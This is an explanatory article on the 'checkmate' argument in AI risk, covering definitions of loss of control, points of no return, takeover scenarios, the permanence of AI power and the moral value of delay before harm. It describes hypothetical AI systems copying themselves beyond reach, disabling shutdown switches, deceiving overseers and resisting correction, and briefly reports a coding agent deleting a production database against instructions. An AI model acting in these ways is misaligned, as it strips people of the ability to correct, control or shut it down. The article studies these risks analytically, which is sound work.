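# The "checkmate" argument in AI risk: whether the delay between losing control and suffering harm changes the outcome

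## What it means to lose control of AI, and when it happens

The checkmate argument holds that once artificial intelligence (AI) systems effectively control the future, the outcome is settled, even if people come to serious harm only years later. The name comes from chess, where a player can be certain to lose long before the game ends. Critics answer that a slow process gives people time to notice what is going wrong and correct it.

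A hypothetical case illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that by 2031 most rich countries rely on AI systems to run their power grids, data centres and weapons factories, and that these systems have aims their makers never intended. That autumn, the systems finish copying themselves onto machines that no person can reach, and they disable the last switches that could cut their power. Nobody suffers at first. Shops stay full, hospitals improve, and the few engineers who suspect something can't act on it. The public finds out in 2034. In 2037 the systems begin diverting farmland and electricity to their own purposes, and people starve.

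The deaths came in 2037, but under the checkmate argument the catastrophe dates to the last point when people could have prevented the famine, in 2031 or earlier. On this view, the six years in between affected when people died but not whether they did.

### Competing definitions

Loss of control means that people can no longer stop, correct or redirect AI systems that shape what happens to them. Published definitions vary a good deal, and some of the differences would change when control counts as lost.

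The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, note that by this definition small losses of control have arguably happened already. They cite a coding system that wiped an entire production database after its users had told it to change nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for governments, uses a much stricter definition, under which AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition's definition required "no clear path to regaining control".

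The 2026 wording covers cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible, and the checkmate argument depends on the difference. Only the impossible cases resemble checkmate. In the costly cases, people can still regain control, and the years before harm matter a great deal. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds an emergency plan on this distinction. The plan calls for containment in costly cases, which at the extreme means shutting down power grids and accepting the damage. For impossible cases, it includes preparation beforehand but no response. Gruetzemacher adds that the impossible cases need not end in extinction, since people might live on at the margins in an arrangement that stays locked in indefinitely. Physical shutdown controls on power plants, kept in human hands and installed in time, would turn some impossible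 cases into costly ones. Whether 2031 was too late in the invented case therefore depends partly on what people built in 2028.

Definitions also differ on whose control is lost. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues define it as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) refers instead to a human operator who can no longer prevent or constrain what the model does. If a developer lost control of a system in 2029 but a government could still cut the electricity until 2031, the last remedy would disappear only in 2031.

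Definitions also differ on how control can be lost. In active loss of control, AI systems work against human oversight, for instance by deceiving the people who monitor them. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising oversight. They hand decisions to AI systems because competitors do, or because they have come to trust the systems, until the decisions grow too complex or opaque for anyone to step in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both kinds. The safety report discusses the active kind and mentions the passive kind only in a footnote, and Uuk and colleagues exclude passive loss from their study.

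Both active and passive loss of control can happen quickly or slowly. An active loss could be slow if an AI system undermined its overseers over a decade, and a passive one could be fast if a panicking government handed its army over to AI in a week. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes decisive loss, a quick and open takeover, from accumulative loss, in which weaknesses build up until some trigger makes the whole system fail. The best-known slow version is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in work, government and culture.

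The 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World*, by a former risk modeller at the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats loss of control as more a process than a moment. It describes a chain of failures, such as a system breaking containment, a legislature missing its chance to pass a law, or a court ruling badly, in which each failure makes the next more likely. The essay allows that the chain may end in a point of no return, and the checkmate argument requires no more than that. A long process can still have a last moment when someone could have stopped it, though people living through it would struggle to say when that moment came.

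An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs, whether by force, by deception or because people delegated it to them. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano says that after a takeover, AI systems would be in charge as humans are today, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This definition does not require any deaths. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after it, but he would consider a takeover a disaster even if everyone survived.

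An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but a takeover that killed nobody would also qualify if it permanently closed off most of that potential.

### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues try to organize the definitions by ranking scenarios by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They sort events into three degrees. A deviation causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it, though doing so may take enormous resources. A strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

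To place real examples on the scales, the group reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. Four of those ended in human extinction. The group converted each damage figure into a score with the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴),

so that damage of $550 trillion scores 100. About $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national-level emergencies, scores 62 and marks the top of the "deviation" range.

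The checkmate argument requires both scales because it concerns a state of very low severity and very high persistence, such as the world of 2032 in the invented case, where the shops are full and there is no off switch. The graph cannot show such a state because Stix and colleagues, lacking separate data on persistence, used the same dollar estimate for both scores. All 12 scenarios therefore have equal severity and persistence. Stix and colleagues call the graph experimental and invite better measures. They also concede in a footnote that for the extinction scenarios it might make sense to record the event just before extinction. Even with separate estimates, neither scale would measure how long a harmless-looking period lasts.

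### Control over what?

Most of these definitions concern control over the AI systems themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a definition should instead start from why people want control over AI, which is to have food, shelter, company and a say in their lives. It gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook. The paper therefore defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would be met without any action.

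On this view, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts, for example, judges can no longer do their work, even though no AI has replaced them. People might also keep reliable control over what they care about without directly controlling every AI system around them. Control also has levels, and people can lose it at a low level while keeping it at higher ones. By this standard, losses of control are common and mostly reversible. The checkmate argument depends on a loss at the top level, where humanity can no longer choose or change its direction.

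Under this definition, people are not in control between 2031 and 2037, even though they still get most of what they want. For Chin and colleagues, being in control means acting to bring a goal about and being able to set new goals when the old ones fail. In the invented case, people eat because the systems have not yet found another use for the land. If people decided in 2033 to run the farms differently, they could not do so.

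### Four dates

Four dates are enough to keep the dispute straight.

| Date | In the invented case | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 2026 | People can still choose among many courses of action |
| Loss of control | 2031 | The last means of stopping the AI systems disappears |
| Discovery | 2034 | People learn that they have lost control |
| Harm | 2037 | People begin to starve |

The point of no return is the last moment at which a given group, using given means, could still prevent a given outcome. Approach time runs from today until that point, and harm delay runs from that point until serious harm appears. Counting from 2026, if the point of no return is in 2031 and serious harm appears in 2037, the approach time is five years and the harm delay is six. In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo stressed that the point of no return can come before AI systems hold any power.

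The word "slow" can describe either the approach time before people lose control or the harm delay afterward. If people lost control in 2027 and came to harm in 2060, the disaster would be 34 years away, but they would have only one year to prevent it. Losing control in 2040 and coming to harm in 2041 would bring the disaster 19 years sooner but leave fourteen years to prevent it. Critics who say that slowness brings opportunity are right about approach time. For the same to be true of harm delay, they have to show that people could recover control after losing it, which would mean the loss was not yet a point of no return.

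Only some of the approach time is usable. The research group AI Impacts compares the problem to stopping a car. The car travels some distance before the driver reacts, and more while braking, so even perfect brakes do not help a driver who has no time to press the pedal. Governments react slowly, and Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, notes that safety standards can take years to develop or change. Christiano sees a high risk of takeover within three years and some risk within six to twelve months. If he is right, a standard that takes four years to write may arrive after the point of no return, however long the harm delay is.

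The date of discovery is the least certain of the four, and it may not come before the harm does. Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe scenarios people may be unable to detect an incident after deployment, trace its cause or recover from it. Gruetzemacher, who treats detection as a separate task from response, points out that some losses of control could happen faster than humans can make decisions. A warning in 2029 would have let people act on the problem that they only discover in 2034. Whether AI systems give such warnings has to be determined from evidence, whichever definition of losing control is used.

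Whether there is a harm delay depends on what counts as harm. Barrett and colleagues report one view that losing control of an AI is itself a psychological harm. On that view, the harm began in 2031. Writers more commonly treat loss of control as a hazardous state that may lead to harm later, and there is a harm delay only on this view.

### Check, checkmate and lost positions

In chess, a king is in check when an enemy piece attacks it. The player must respond immediately by moving the king, blocking the attack or capturing the attacker. If no legal move does this, the position is checkmate and the game is over. A forced mate is a sequence that ends in checkmate whatever the defender plays, and it can be two moves long or fifty. A position is lost if the opponent can win with correct play whatever the player does, which can be true many moves before checkmate.

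Despite its name, the checkmate argument is about lost positions, in which a player still has moves but will lose if the opponent plays correctly. Some of those moves may look attractive, and the player may be ahead in material and believe they are winning. Similarly, according to the argument, people in 2032 can still pass laws, hold elections and build hospitals, but none of this changes the outcome. Club players often save lost positions, however, because their opponents blunder. If humanity's position were lost only against flawless AI systems, the delay between losing control and suffering harm would still have some value, because the systems might make mistakes during it.

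The idea that machines might come to rule is much older than the chess comparison. The computing pioneer Alan Turing raised it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage we should expect them to take control. He cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* as a precedent. Turing was discussing who would end up in charge, and he gave no date for any harm.

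"Checkmate argument" is a descriptive label for a line of reasoning, and the phrase has no known originator. The chess comparison was in print by 2000, when Whitby and Oliver (2000) examined and rejected it in *A metaphor*, part of a longer paper on avoiding a robot takeover. They wrote that the comparison "is simple, and it is wrong." They asked how the "mate" would come about. Robots might build up their forces steadily, dominate the whole board and wait for people to resign, or they might win by subterfuge. Whitby and Oliver also imagined a smothered mate, in which a king is hemmed in by its own pieces. In this case, people's unreasonable fears would cut off research that would have helped them.

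Whitby and Oliver objected that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, two clear sides and players who want to win, and that real life has none of these features. The less the world resembles chess, the weaker the case that a takeover must happen. They therefore advised against connecting intelligent machines to the world without good reason, letting success depend on one kind of intelligence, and giving machines a desire to play. These precautions all apply before the position is lost. They count against the claim that people are bound to reach a lost position, but they don't address what anyone could do after reaching one.

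## The argument step by step, and what a "point of no return" can mean

Written out in full, the checkmate argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Takeover: at some date, AI systems come to hold decisive power over what happens to people.
2. Permanence: whatever people do afterwards, the systems can keep that power.
3. Bad aims: the systems use that power for aims that are very bad for people.
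4. Conclusion: the very bad outcome follows, whether the harm begins a week after the takeover or ten years after it.

The conclusion follows only if both the systems' power and their aims are permanent. If AI systems held power for ten years before causing harm, their aims might change in that time, and the harm might never happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed this in his book *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that an unfriendly superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences. "Our fate would be sealed," he concluded. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which quotes him, describes a school of thought in which the harm comes later, whenever the AI chooses to divert resources away from human use.

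All three premises are empirical claims about what AI systems will be able to do and what they will try to do. Any of them could be false while the other two are true.

Whether a takeover happens depends partly on how hard it is. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that the classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and by many routes. Without that assumption, an AI deciding whether to seek power faces a much more complicated choice, because the attempt might fail.

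Someone can also accept takeover and permanence but still reject the conclusion. In the lecture *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), Dean Ball of OpenAI describes companies whose human managers give up control because they only slow the business down. If this happened across the world economy, humans would lose their dominant position in commerce. Ball thinks no one knows what would happen after that. Machines that held humans in high regard might share the wealth with them, or people might matter less and less.

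Some people in the AI industry would hand over control on purpose. Critics call this handoverism, and *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) describes it as planning for AI systems to take over the world for the right reasons. The essay opposes the idea, though its author knows of no better plan except not building superintelligence. Supporters of a handover dispute only the premise about bad aims. Permanence might appeal to them, since it would lock in a good result.

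### Too late before any takeover

Under the takeover premise, the decisive date is when AI systems gain power. Kokotajlo puts it earlier. His essay, posted on 21 October 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum where many writers on AI risk publish, began with career planning. If AI may take over soon, a career plan that takes a long time to produce results looks like a bad idea, because the takeover may come first. Kokotajlo agreed with this reasoning but thought people were using the wrong date. He wrote that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. This might come years before milestones such as the deployment of superhuman AI or a doubling of the world economy within four years.

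He gave three examples of being too late while people still run the world.

In one, a company has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it isolated from the outside world. Nobody knows how to align it, or make its aims match what people want. Other groups will soon build and release their own version, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned system would be strong enough to oppose theirs. Kokotajlo's conclusion states the checkmate argument: "Even if it takes years to actually conquer the world, it's already game over."

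In another example, many weak AI systems, each good at a narrow task and none superhuman, have spread through the economy and are beginning to speed it up. Their abilities improve much faster than the methods for keeping them safe. So much money is at stake that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down or keep AI out of positions of power. People wish they had done the safety research earlier, or built a political movement when there was less opposition.

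In the remaining example, AI is good at persuasion and not much else. Ideological groups with more money and data have better persuasion tools and dominate the attention of companies and governments. Everything has become so tribal that nobody can get decision-makers to take AI risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the community of people worried about AI breaks up or gets worse at finding the truth.

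No AI holds decisive power yet in any of these examples. With the isolated superhuman agent, the takeover premise is about to come true and nobody can prevent it. In the other two, people could still switch the machines off but couldn't persuade governments and companies to do so. Including these two cases makes Kokotajlo's claim broader than the checkmate argument and easier to doubt, because political majorities change more readily than the balance of power between people and a superintelligence would.

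Kokotajlo says the philosopher Toby Ord had made basically the same point about existential risk in general. Ord was discussing how to date a catastrophe. By a given year, humanity might have gone extinct, civilisation might have collapsed irrevocably, or the climate might have passed a point of no return with the effects still far off. Ord advised focusing on "the time of action", when people can still do something, rather than on when the event happens.

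### What this means for planning

Suppose a research project that could prevent an AI takeover starts at the end of 2026 and takes five years. People will lose control at the end of 2029, and harm will begin at the end of 2036. The project will finish two years after people lose control, too late to prevent the takeover or the harm that follows. Someone who looks only at the date of harm will think it finishes with five years to spare.

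Nobody knows these dates, but the reasoning also works with probabilities. Say people are equally likely to lose control in three years or in fifteen. The five-year project then has a 50% chance of finishing in time. A two-year project that does 60% as much good is certain to finish in time, so on average it does more good (60 units against 50). The two-year project is the better choice whether harm follows the loss of control by a month or by fifty years, because the calculation doesn't depend on the date of harm.

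The example treats the longer project as worthless until it is complete, but real projects often produce something useful along the way. A safety technique that half works in 2028 might be worth more than a finished one in 2031. Kokotajlo later added to his essay that a person deciding whether to go to graduate school should also consider points of no return unrelated to AI, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic.

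Rapid economic growth, a popular candidate for a signal that time is running out, may come too late to serve as a warning. A follow-up essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that growth speeds up only some time after AI systems acquire the abilities that cause it. Predicting AI progress from economic growth is therefore like predicting fossil fuel use from the temperature record. The point of no return would also be an effect of AI abilities, and the abilities that make people lose control could arrive before or after those that speed up growth. If they arrive before, anyone waiting for the economy to take off before acting could wait too long.

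### Is the argument true by definition?

Some definitions of "loss of control" would make the checkmate argument trivial. If the term covers only the cases in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* where regaining control is impossible, then people cannot recover from it by definition.

"Point of no return" has a similar weakness. Every preventable disaster has a last moment when people could have stopped it, even if that moment comes one second before impact. Kokotajlo called his idea obvious but underappreciated.

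The argument is substantive if the takeover premise describes a situation that an observer could check at the time and doesn't mention whether people can recover. In the invented case from the previous section, the description would be that by the end of 2031 the systems run on machines no person can reach, and people have no switch that can cut their power. The permanence premise is then a prediction that people in this situation will not regain control. It could be wrong, because engineers might find a flaw that all the copies share, or the machines might need spare parts that only people know how to make.

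The length of the delay before harm is a factual matter too. If the last chance to prevent a famine comes one day before it starts, the argument is sound but has little practical use, because anyone who treats the famine itself as the deadline will be off by only a day. The argument becomes important if the last chance comes years earlier, when nothing seems wrong. So a defender of the argument has to show both that people could not recover from some recognisable situation and that they could be in it long before they suffer.

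### The ball and the net

When LessWrong users reviewed the forum's best posts from 2020, one reviewer agreed with Kokotajlo that people have to act before an outcome to prevent it. But the reviewer complained that the essay treated the point of no return as a feature of the world rather than of somebody's plans.

The reviewer's example was a falling one-kilogram ball. The moment when it becomes impossible to stop the ball from hitting the ground depends on what is available to stop it. If the only tool is a net that breaks above a certain load, the point of no return is the moment when the ball is moving too fast for the net to catch without breaking.

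Some numbers make this clearer. The ball gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, so after *t* seconds its momentum is 9.8 × *t* kilogram-metres per second. (The reviewer gave the net's strength in units of force, but the calculation needs a limit on momentum.) For a net that can absorb a momentum of *X*,

point of no return = *X* / 9.8 seconds after the ball starts to fall.

A ball dropped from 100 metres hits the ground after about 4.5 seconds. With a net that can absorb 19.6 units, the point of no return comes at two seconds, two and a half seconds before impact. With a net twice as strong, the same fall has its point of no return at four seconds, half a second before impact. The reviewer said it would make no sense to use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because that point depends on the net's strength.

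Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with all of this. He conceded that his essay might have misleadingly suggested that the point of no return was an objective fact about the world, though he had not believed that. He also pointed out that he had defined the point relative to a "we", a group of people who have some influence now and could end up with drastically less.

The reviewer still objected that influence over real events is so complicated that there is probably no identifiable point of no return. The reviewer added that a pessimist who expects powerful AI soon should think most of the chances to influence events are already gone. Some were lost when OpenAI launched, some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo answered that he meant loss relative to the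 influence people have today. On his definition, chances lost in the past do not count, and the point of no return comes when the little influence that remains is mostly gone.

Another participant defended the essay as a simplified model, pointing out that if every conceivable action is allowed, there is almost no point of no return, because somebody could always, in principle, type out the code for a friendly AI. Nobody knows what to type, so this possibility doesn't help with planning.

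The checkmate argument survives the objection but needs to be more specific. Once someone specifies who could intervene and how, the date of the point of no return is a matter of fact, and if no available intervention can work in time, the harm will happen. A useful warning therefore identifies a group and the means it could use. In November 2026, Common Dreams reported a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. That claim covers only Congress and the laws it could pass, and other bodies could have more time or less.

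The example also suggests how to gain time, since a stronger net moves the point of no return closer to the ground. Christiano and Wiblin make a similar proposal, and Christiano thinks AI developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when stopping matters most. A stronger net has to be in place before the ball passes it, so preparing it uses up approach time and can't be left until the harm delay.

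### If influence fades gradually

Kokotajlo allowed that people might lose influence over several years rather than in a day, and that the loss might already have begun. Chin and colleagues think partial losses have been possible for a long time.

The argument does not require all influence to be lost on a single date. Suppose the best plan available in 2026 would cut the chance of catastrophe by 40 percentage points, the best in 2028 by 25, the best in 2030 by 10, and the best in 2032 by only 2. Suppose also that harm begins in 2037. If influence falls steadily between those years, someone who calls any reduction below 15 points insignificant will put the point of no return in 2029, and someone who sets the limit at 5 points will put it in 2031. Both limits are arbitrary, and Kokotajlo's phrase "significantly less influence" does not specify which to use.

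In this version, the value of a year depends on how much people can still change during it. Delaying the harm from 2037 to 2047 would add ten years in which even the best plan achieves very little, whereas one more year like 2026 would be worth a great deal, so the advice to act early still holds.

The conclusion is weaker, however, because the delay before harm now makes as much difference as people's remaining influence allows, rather than none. Even a small influence can matter a lot. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, cutting its probability by 2 percentage points would save 160 million lives on average. Critics who want people to keep trying after 2032 would be right, even though trying in 2026 would have been far better.

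Influence might also recover, which the example does not allow for. *AI timelines and points of no return*, a 2025 LessWrong discussion, describes a "soft" point of no return, when people could in theory still turn AI systems off but there is no longer enough geopolitical will to do it. According to the post, this will probably come before the "hard" kind and be about as difficult to reverse. A commenter objected that political will might be absent today, appear in a few years and disappear again, which would make "point of no return" an odd term for its absence. For example, China's leader might decide that superintelligence has to be stopped, or voters might elect opponents of AI after the job market collapses.

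The author replied that the post had been unclear, and that the soft point of no return comes when AI interests have captured institutions so thoroughly that no independent will to govern is left. This answers the commenter, but it is a much stronger claim. A government that declines to regulate AI this year is still far from that point. Supporting the claim would require evidence that later governments could not decide differently, and Kokotajlo's examples of entrenched narrow AI and ruined public debate need the same evidence.

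In another LessWrong discussion, *There is no red line*, a participant says the decisive moment is when someone creates an AI with both the intelligence and the desire to disempower people. The participant calls the takeover that follows "an epilogue after the drama is over". On this view, people lose control suddenly even if the takeover is slow. That assumes nobody could contain such a system once it existed, which is close to the permanence premise.

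### Would lost power stay lost?

The argument treats a takeover as a lost position because it assumes the takeover would be permanent. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) cites a proof that gives this assumption some support. Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, optimal strategies tend to acquire power and keep it. However, a trained AI system may not follow an optimal strategy. Uuk and colleagues distinguish systems that seek power from those that are only unpredictable, because power-seeking makes control much harder to regain. They list self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication among the properties that would make this possible, and researchers can test AI systems for all three.

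*Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) makes the fullest case that losing control would be permanent. Anthony Aguirre's employer, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, released the essay on 13 November 2025. He argues that ordinary tools give power to their users, but AI systems will increasingly absorb power as they become more intelligent, general and autonomous. He concludes that the first company or country to build a superintelligence would not control it for long, if at all.

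Aguirre sets a demanding standard for control. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why people could not control a superintelligence. First, control is adversarial, so people would be struggling against a faster, more strategic system and would lose whatever restrictions they had initially placed on it. Second, even a perfectly aligned system would think so much faster and more deeply than people that their control would be impossible or meaningless. Third, competition pushes companies to race and to delegate, which weakens whatever controls they try to build.

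The essay's main illustration is a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of a fast-growing company. During a one-hour meeting, 50 hours pass for everyone else, more than a normal working week. During eight hours of sleep, 400 hours pass. In *Import AI 435*, Jack Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, writes that the staff find well-meaning ways to bypass the executive, shifting more and more decisions to themselves so that the company can run at its own speed (Clark, 2025). He finds the analogy quite persuasive.

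A six-year delay between losing control and suffering harm would be 300 years for the company. If the analogy holds, the AI systems could use the delay far better than people could, and a long delay would give them more time to secure their position.

Nobody in the company needs to be hostile for this to happen. On an interactive site based on his earlier work, Aguirre asks readers to imagine being a newly built AI that is completely loyal to its creator, a potted fern. The fern has left some notes and can answer one question a week, so the AI has to make most decisions itself, and it is doubtful that the fern is in control. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Aguirre distinguished between an AI that is safe and one that is under control. He gave the example of parents, who are aligned with a child and try hard to keep it safe, even though the child does not control them.

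That distinction separates permanence from bad aims. Aguirre says in the summary of his earlier essay *Keep the Future Human* that a superintelligence might treat people well or might not, but the future would belong to it either way. For him, losing control is enough to end the human era. The checkmate argument also needs the premise that the outcome would be bad, and the fern example doesn't support that premise, because a loyal AI would presumably take care of the fern.

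The most obvious assumption behind the slow-executive analogy is that thinking faster means acting faster. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) disputes this, arguing that a new superintelligence would know only what people had already discovered, and that major advances depend on physical experiments that take months or years. Institutions add further delays when they require permission at chokepoints, and in the paper's simulation these delays disproportionately reduced the advantage of the most intelligent agents.

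Suppose, for example, that a human team needs 100 days to solve a problem, and an AI system working 50 times faster needs two. If both must also wait ten days for approval, the totals are 110 and 12 days, and the AI's speed advantage falls from 50 times to about nine. This is good evidence that people might have more approach time than Aguirre expects. Approval delays matter less after a takeover, because a system with decisive power may not have to wait for anyone's approval.

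The analogy also assumes that control means keeping up with decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes another kind of control, in which people set the conditions under which AI systems make decisions instead of reviewing each one. People keep authority over objectives, operating limits and the procedures for stepping in, and they must still be able to correct, restrict or replace the systems. A slow executive could likewise set a budget that no employee could exceed and hire auditors who work at the company's speed. *Being Against Handoverism* discusses the views of the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants to use AI systems in roughly this way, with aligned ones helping people to monitor and restrain the rest, but thinks this will fail on the current path. The auditors would have to be trustworthy, and the executive would be too slow to check whether they were.

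Even if control is lost as Aguirre describes, it might still be recoverable. An executive who wakes up to find the company running itself does not need to understand its last 400 hours of work to close it. Of Aguirre's five requirements, shutdown depends least on keeping up, and a well-meaning company might accept the order. The loss would be permanent only if the company resisted or had made itself impossible to close. That possibility comes from Aguirre's claim that control is adversarial, not from the difference in speed.

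Aguirre accepts that there might be a technical route to a controlled superintelligence. Developers would build systems that they can mathematically prove are safe, and would expand those systems' abilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities. His argument for permanence therefore applies to the present path, and people would have to change that path during the approach time.

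Developers might also build systems that let people take power back. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down, even though it has incentives to resist. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* compares this to a constitutional limit on a ruler, who accepts that others can narrow or revoke the ruler's mandate. A corrigible system could hold enormous power without people losing control permanently, and they could change their minds in the years before any harm. Researchers don't yet know whether they can make a system corrigible once it is capable enough to resist.

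## Whether the years before harm have value of their own

The claim that the delay before harm makes no difference can be factual, meaning that nothing people do during the delay will prevent the harm, or moral, meaning that the years themselves are worth little. Someone can accept either claim without accepting the other.

Prisoners on death row are in a comparable position. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites figures showing that people sentenced to death in the United States survive for about 22 years on average and that only 16% are eventually executed. A prisoner can value those 22 years both as years of life and as time in which a court might overturn the sentence. According to the checkmate argument, no one could prevent the harm after an AI takeover, but people would still have the years of life before it.

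### The long-term view

Many writers on existential catastrophe judge an outcome by how much of humanity's long-term potential survives it. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), assumes that a life has the same value whenever it occurs, and whether or not the person exists yet. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ people (ten million billion) could live on it. Settling space would make the number far larger. Toby Ord holds a similar view, and *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) quotes him as saying that "something extraordinarily vast and valuable" lies beyond the present period of danger.

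On this view, a takeover that permanently destroys this potential is almost equally bad whether people starve next week or in fifty years, because fifty years is one twenty-millionth of a billion years. Bostrom's classification of existential catastrophes includes a type that resembles the delayed case. In this type, a civilisation reaches mature technology and uses it well for a time, but the good state was never sustainable. He describes the result as "a flash of value, followed by perpetual dusk or darkness."

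Bostrom (2003) gives the arithmetic behind this attitude to time in *Astronomical Waste*. The paper is about delays to space settlement, but the same reasoning applies to delays before a disaster. If a good future would last a billion years, raising its probability by one percentage point is worth 1% of it, or ten million years. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. A person could also dismiss the delay without believing in a vast future. Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that, from an impersonal standpoint, it doesn't matter exactly when humanity ends.

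### Thirty more years for eight billion people

Others give most weight to people alive today. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) supports faster AI development largely because he expects it to help billions of living people through better medicine and greater prosperity. He points out that hardly anyone asks about effects over billions of years except in debates about AI.

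Suppose that AI systems take over, let everyone live well for thirty years and then kill them all. With a steady population of about 8 billion, the delay provides

8 billion people × 30 years = 240 billion person-years.

Some of those years would go to people not yet born. About 170,000 people die each day, so at that rate roughly 1.9 billion would die of ordinary causes during the thirty years. If all of them are alive today and their deaths are evenly spread, today's population gets about 212 billion person-years. The rest goes to people born after the takeover, none of whom would live past thirty. The AI systems kill 8 billion people with or without the delay.

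People now alive have about 40 years left on average, so they would lose 320 billion person-years if they were all killed immediately. The delay would save 212 billion of those, or about two-thirds. Someone who counts only these people should value the delay as highly as a measure that cut the chance of immediate extinction from 100% to about 34%.

Thirty good years before the end count for much less on the long-term view. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years adds up to 10¹⁸ person-years, about four million times the 240 billion in those thirty years. By that count, the thirty years are worth about as much as reducing the probability of catastrophe by one in four million.

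The delay can be a large benefit without making the takeover any less of a disaster, because the two judgements use different comparisons. Mogensen discusses a parallel problem about death, in which a young woman steps off the kerb without looking and a bus kills her. She lost a few weeks of life if the alternative was that the same crash injured her and she died a few weeks later, but she lost decades if the alternative was no crash. Likewise, people who live for thirty years after a takeover have gained thirty years compared with dying in it. But how bad the takeover was depends on the comparison with a world in which it never happened, and compared with that world they have lost the rest of their lives.

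The calculation also assumes that the thirty years are good. If people discovered after ten years that they had lost control and were going to die, the other twenty might be full of dread, and many couples might decide not to have children. The delay could be worth more to people if they did not know they had lost control, even though anyone hoping to regain it would want to find out early.

### Discounting and uncertainty

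The long-term view needs several premises to reach its enormous totals, and one is that later years count as much as earlier ones. Many economists discount the future, counting a benefit for less the later it comes. If the population and its quality of life stay constant, and the discount rate is *r* per year, then the share of the whole future's value that falls in the first *T* years is

share = 1 − e^(−*rT*).

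| Annual discount rate | Share of all future value in the first 30 years |
|---|---|
| 0% (over a billion years) | 0.000003% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 3% | 59% |

At an annual discount rate of 3%, which Bostrom uses in his timing paper, a thirty-year delay would preserve more than half of the future's total value. Few longtermists would accept that rate for moral purposes. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly consider it inappropriate to value people's welfare less because they live later. Population growth would also weaken the effect by offsetting some of the discount.

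Uncertainty about survival can shorten the expected future in much the same way. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom reports that people who have studied the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%. Suppose people avoid an AI takeover but face a 10% risk from other causes in every century after that. Humanity's expected future would then be about 950 years, not a billion, and the thirty-year delay would be worth about 3% of it. The long-term view therefore depends on the danger falling at some point. Ord argues that it will, because a period this risky is unlikely to last more than a few centuries before humanity either gets through it or fails to survive.

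A long future might also not be good. Mogensen notes that the philosopher Derek Parfit only leaned towards thinking humanity's future would be worth having, and that others are confident it would not be, because of human suffering or the treatment of animals. For someone who expects the good and the bad to cancel out, 10¹⁶ future lives add no expected value, and the welfare of people now alive may be the only thing left to consider.

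The view that favours living people also relies on a fragile assumption, that they had only 40 years left to live. On that assumption, the 30-year delay restored two-thirds of their loss. If AI could have cured ageing, they stood to lose far more, and 30 years would be a small part of it.

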